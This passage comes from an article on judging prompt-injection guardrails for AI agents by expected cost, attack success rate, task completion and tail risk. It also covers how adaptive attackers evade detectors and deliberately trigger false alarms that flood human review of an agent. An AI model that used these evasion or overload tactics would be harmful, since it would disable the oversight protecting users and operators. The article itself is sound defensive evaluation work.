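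CapLite dominates CaMeL because it completes more tasks, lets fewer attacks through and uses less than a fifth of the tokens. No other option is dominated, so a buyer can rule out only CaMeL without estimating attack frequency or losses. That leaves five options.

Xu and colleagues designed CapLite themselves, though they also ran two attacks aimed at its weaknesses, and neither succeeded. CapLite asks the user to confirm some actions, and the tests counted those runs as failures, so its completion rate might be higher in real use.

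An option that is dominated on average may not be dominated on the buyer's own model. On Gemma-4-12B, for example, CaMeL's task completion rate under attack was 13.5 points higher than CapLite's. A dominated guardrail can also be worth adding to a better one. Ulvila and Gaffney combined the detector from their example with one that was worse at every setting, and the expected cost fell from about 0.009 to 0.005 because each caught intrusions the other missed. They assumed the two detectors make independent mistakes, but guardrails that look for the same signs will often miss the same attacks, so the evaluator should test the combination.

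Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a guardrail vendor, propose in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any reduction in the remaining risk must reduce utility or usability. That is true along a frontier, where no option is better on everything, but not for a buyer who starts with a dominated guardrail and could switch, for example from CaMeL to CapLite.

Some papers combine measures into a ratio, which can hide the trade-off. Xu and colleagues divide completion under attack by thousands of tokens, which gives CapLite 1.69 and Progent 0.64. But Progent's completion rate on benign tasks is 15.7 points higher. If each completed task is worth USD 5, that difference is worth about 79 cents per task. Progent also uses 46,000 more tokens, which cost less than half a cent at USD 0.10 per million. The ratio makes sense only when the token budget is the main constraint.

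### Rare disasters and adapting attackers

Critics of expected cost object that an average hides the losses that matter most. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost USD 1,000 each and the other costs USD 4.9 million. The average is about USD 50,000, as in the example, but in most months the guardrail costs USD 18,333 and prevents only about USD 1,800 in losses. It will look like a waste of money for years, and the company may remove it before it prevents one of the large losses.

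The average is also a poor guide for a company that couldn't survive a loss of USD 4.9 million. It should look at the chance of a disaster instead. With 120 attacks a year, that chance is

1 − 0.99^(120 × ASR)

| ASR | Successful attacks per year | Chance of a disaster within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no guardrail) | 24 | 21% |
| 15% | 18 | 17% |
| 2% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the company can accept a 5 percent chance of a disaster, the ASR must be no higher than about 4.3 percent. The company can then compare the costs of the guardrails that meet this limit, which is based on its own situation instead of a round number. The limit still depends on how often attacks occur and what share of successful attacks become disasters, and there may be almost no data on that share.

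Break-even values help here because a manager may not know the true rate of breaches but may still have a firm view on whether it is above or below a given figure. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) calculates when automating security work with language models pays off. If a breach costs USD 10.22 million, one of its fully automated set-ups breaks even at about one breach every seven years.

The other objection is that attackers respond to the guardrail, so past averages don't predict future losses. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that intruders can partly control three of the inputs by attacking more often, finding attacks that the detector misses, and sending harmless traffic that triggers false alarms.

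The net-benefit formula has no term for false alarms that attackers cause on purpose. Arunkumar and colleagues treat causing them as a separate attacker goal, because their guardrail refers suspicious cases to a person, and enough referrals would stop the agent from doing useful work. In the example, if each of the 10 attacks a month triggered 100 referrals and each referral took 10 minutes, staff would spend 167 hours a month on them. At USD 100 an hour, that would add USD 16,667 a month, nearly doubling the guardrail's cost.

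Cárdenas and colleagues propose comparing worst cases. The buyer sets a range for each input that attackers can influence, finds the highest expected cost they could cause within those ranges, and chooses the detector for which that cost is lowest. Suppose guardrail A has the ranges from the example, with an ASR between 2 and 15 percent and a completion loss between 2 and 5 points. Guardrail B has an ASR between 6 and 8 percent and always loses 3 points. Their other costs are the same:

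| Guardrail | Best monthly result | Worst monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| A | USD 71,667 | −USD 8,333 |
| B | USD 46,667 | USD 36,667 |

A would do better on a benchmark with fixed attacks, but B is the better choice for a buyer who expects attackers to adapt. The comparison depends on accurate ranges, which Cárdenas and colleagues admit aren't easy to estimate. Very wide ranges would make almost any guardrail look bad in the worst case.

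A larger paired comparison is worth paying for because it could narrow the range for A's completion loss and settle whether A would pay for itself. With A's adaptive ASR at 15 percent, the break-even completion loss is 3.3 points, which lies inside the current range of 2 to 5. Measuring A's computing cost of USD 1,000 a month more precisely could not settle the question.
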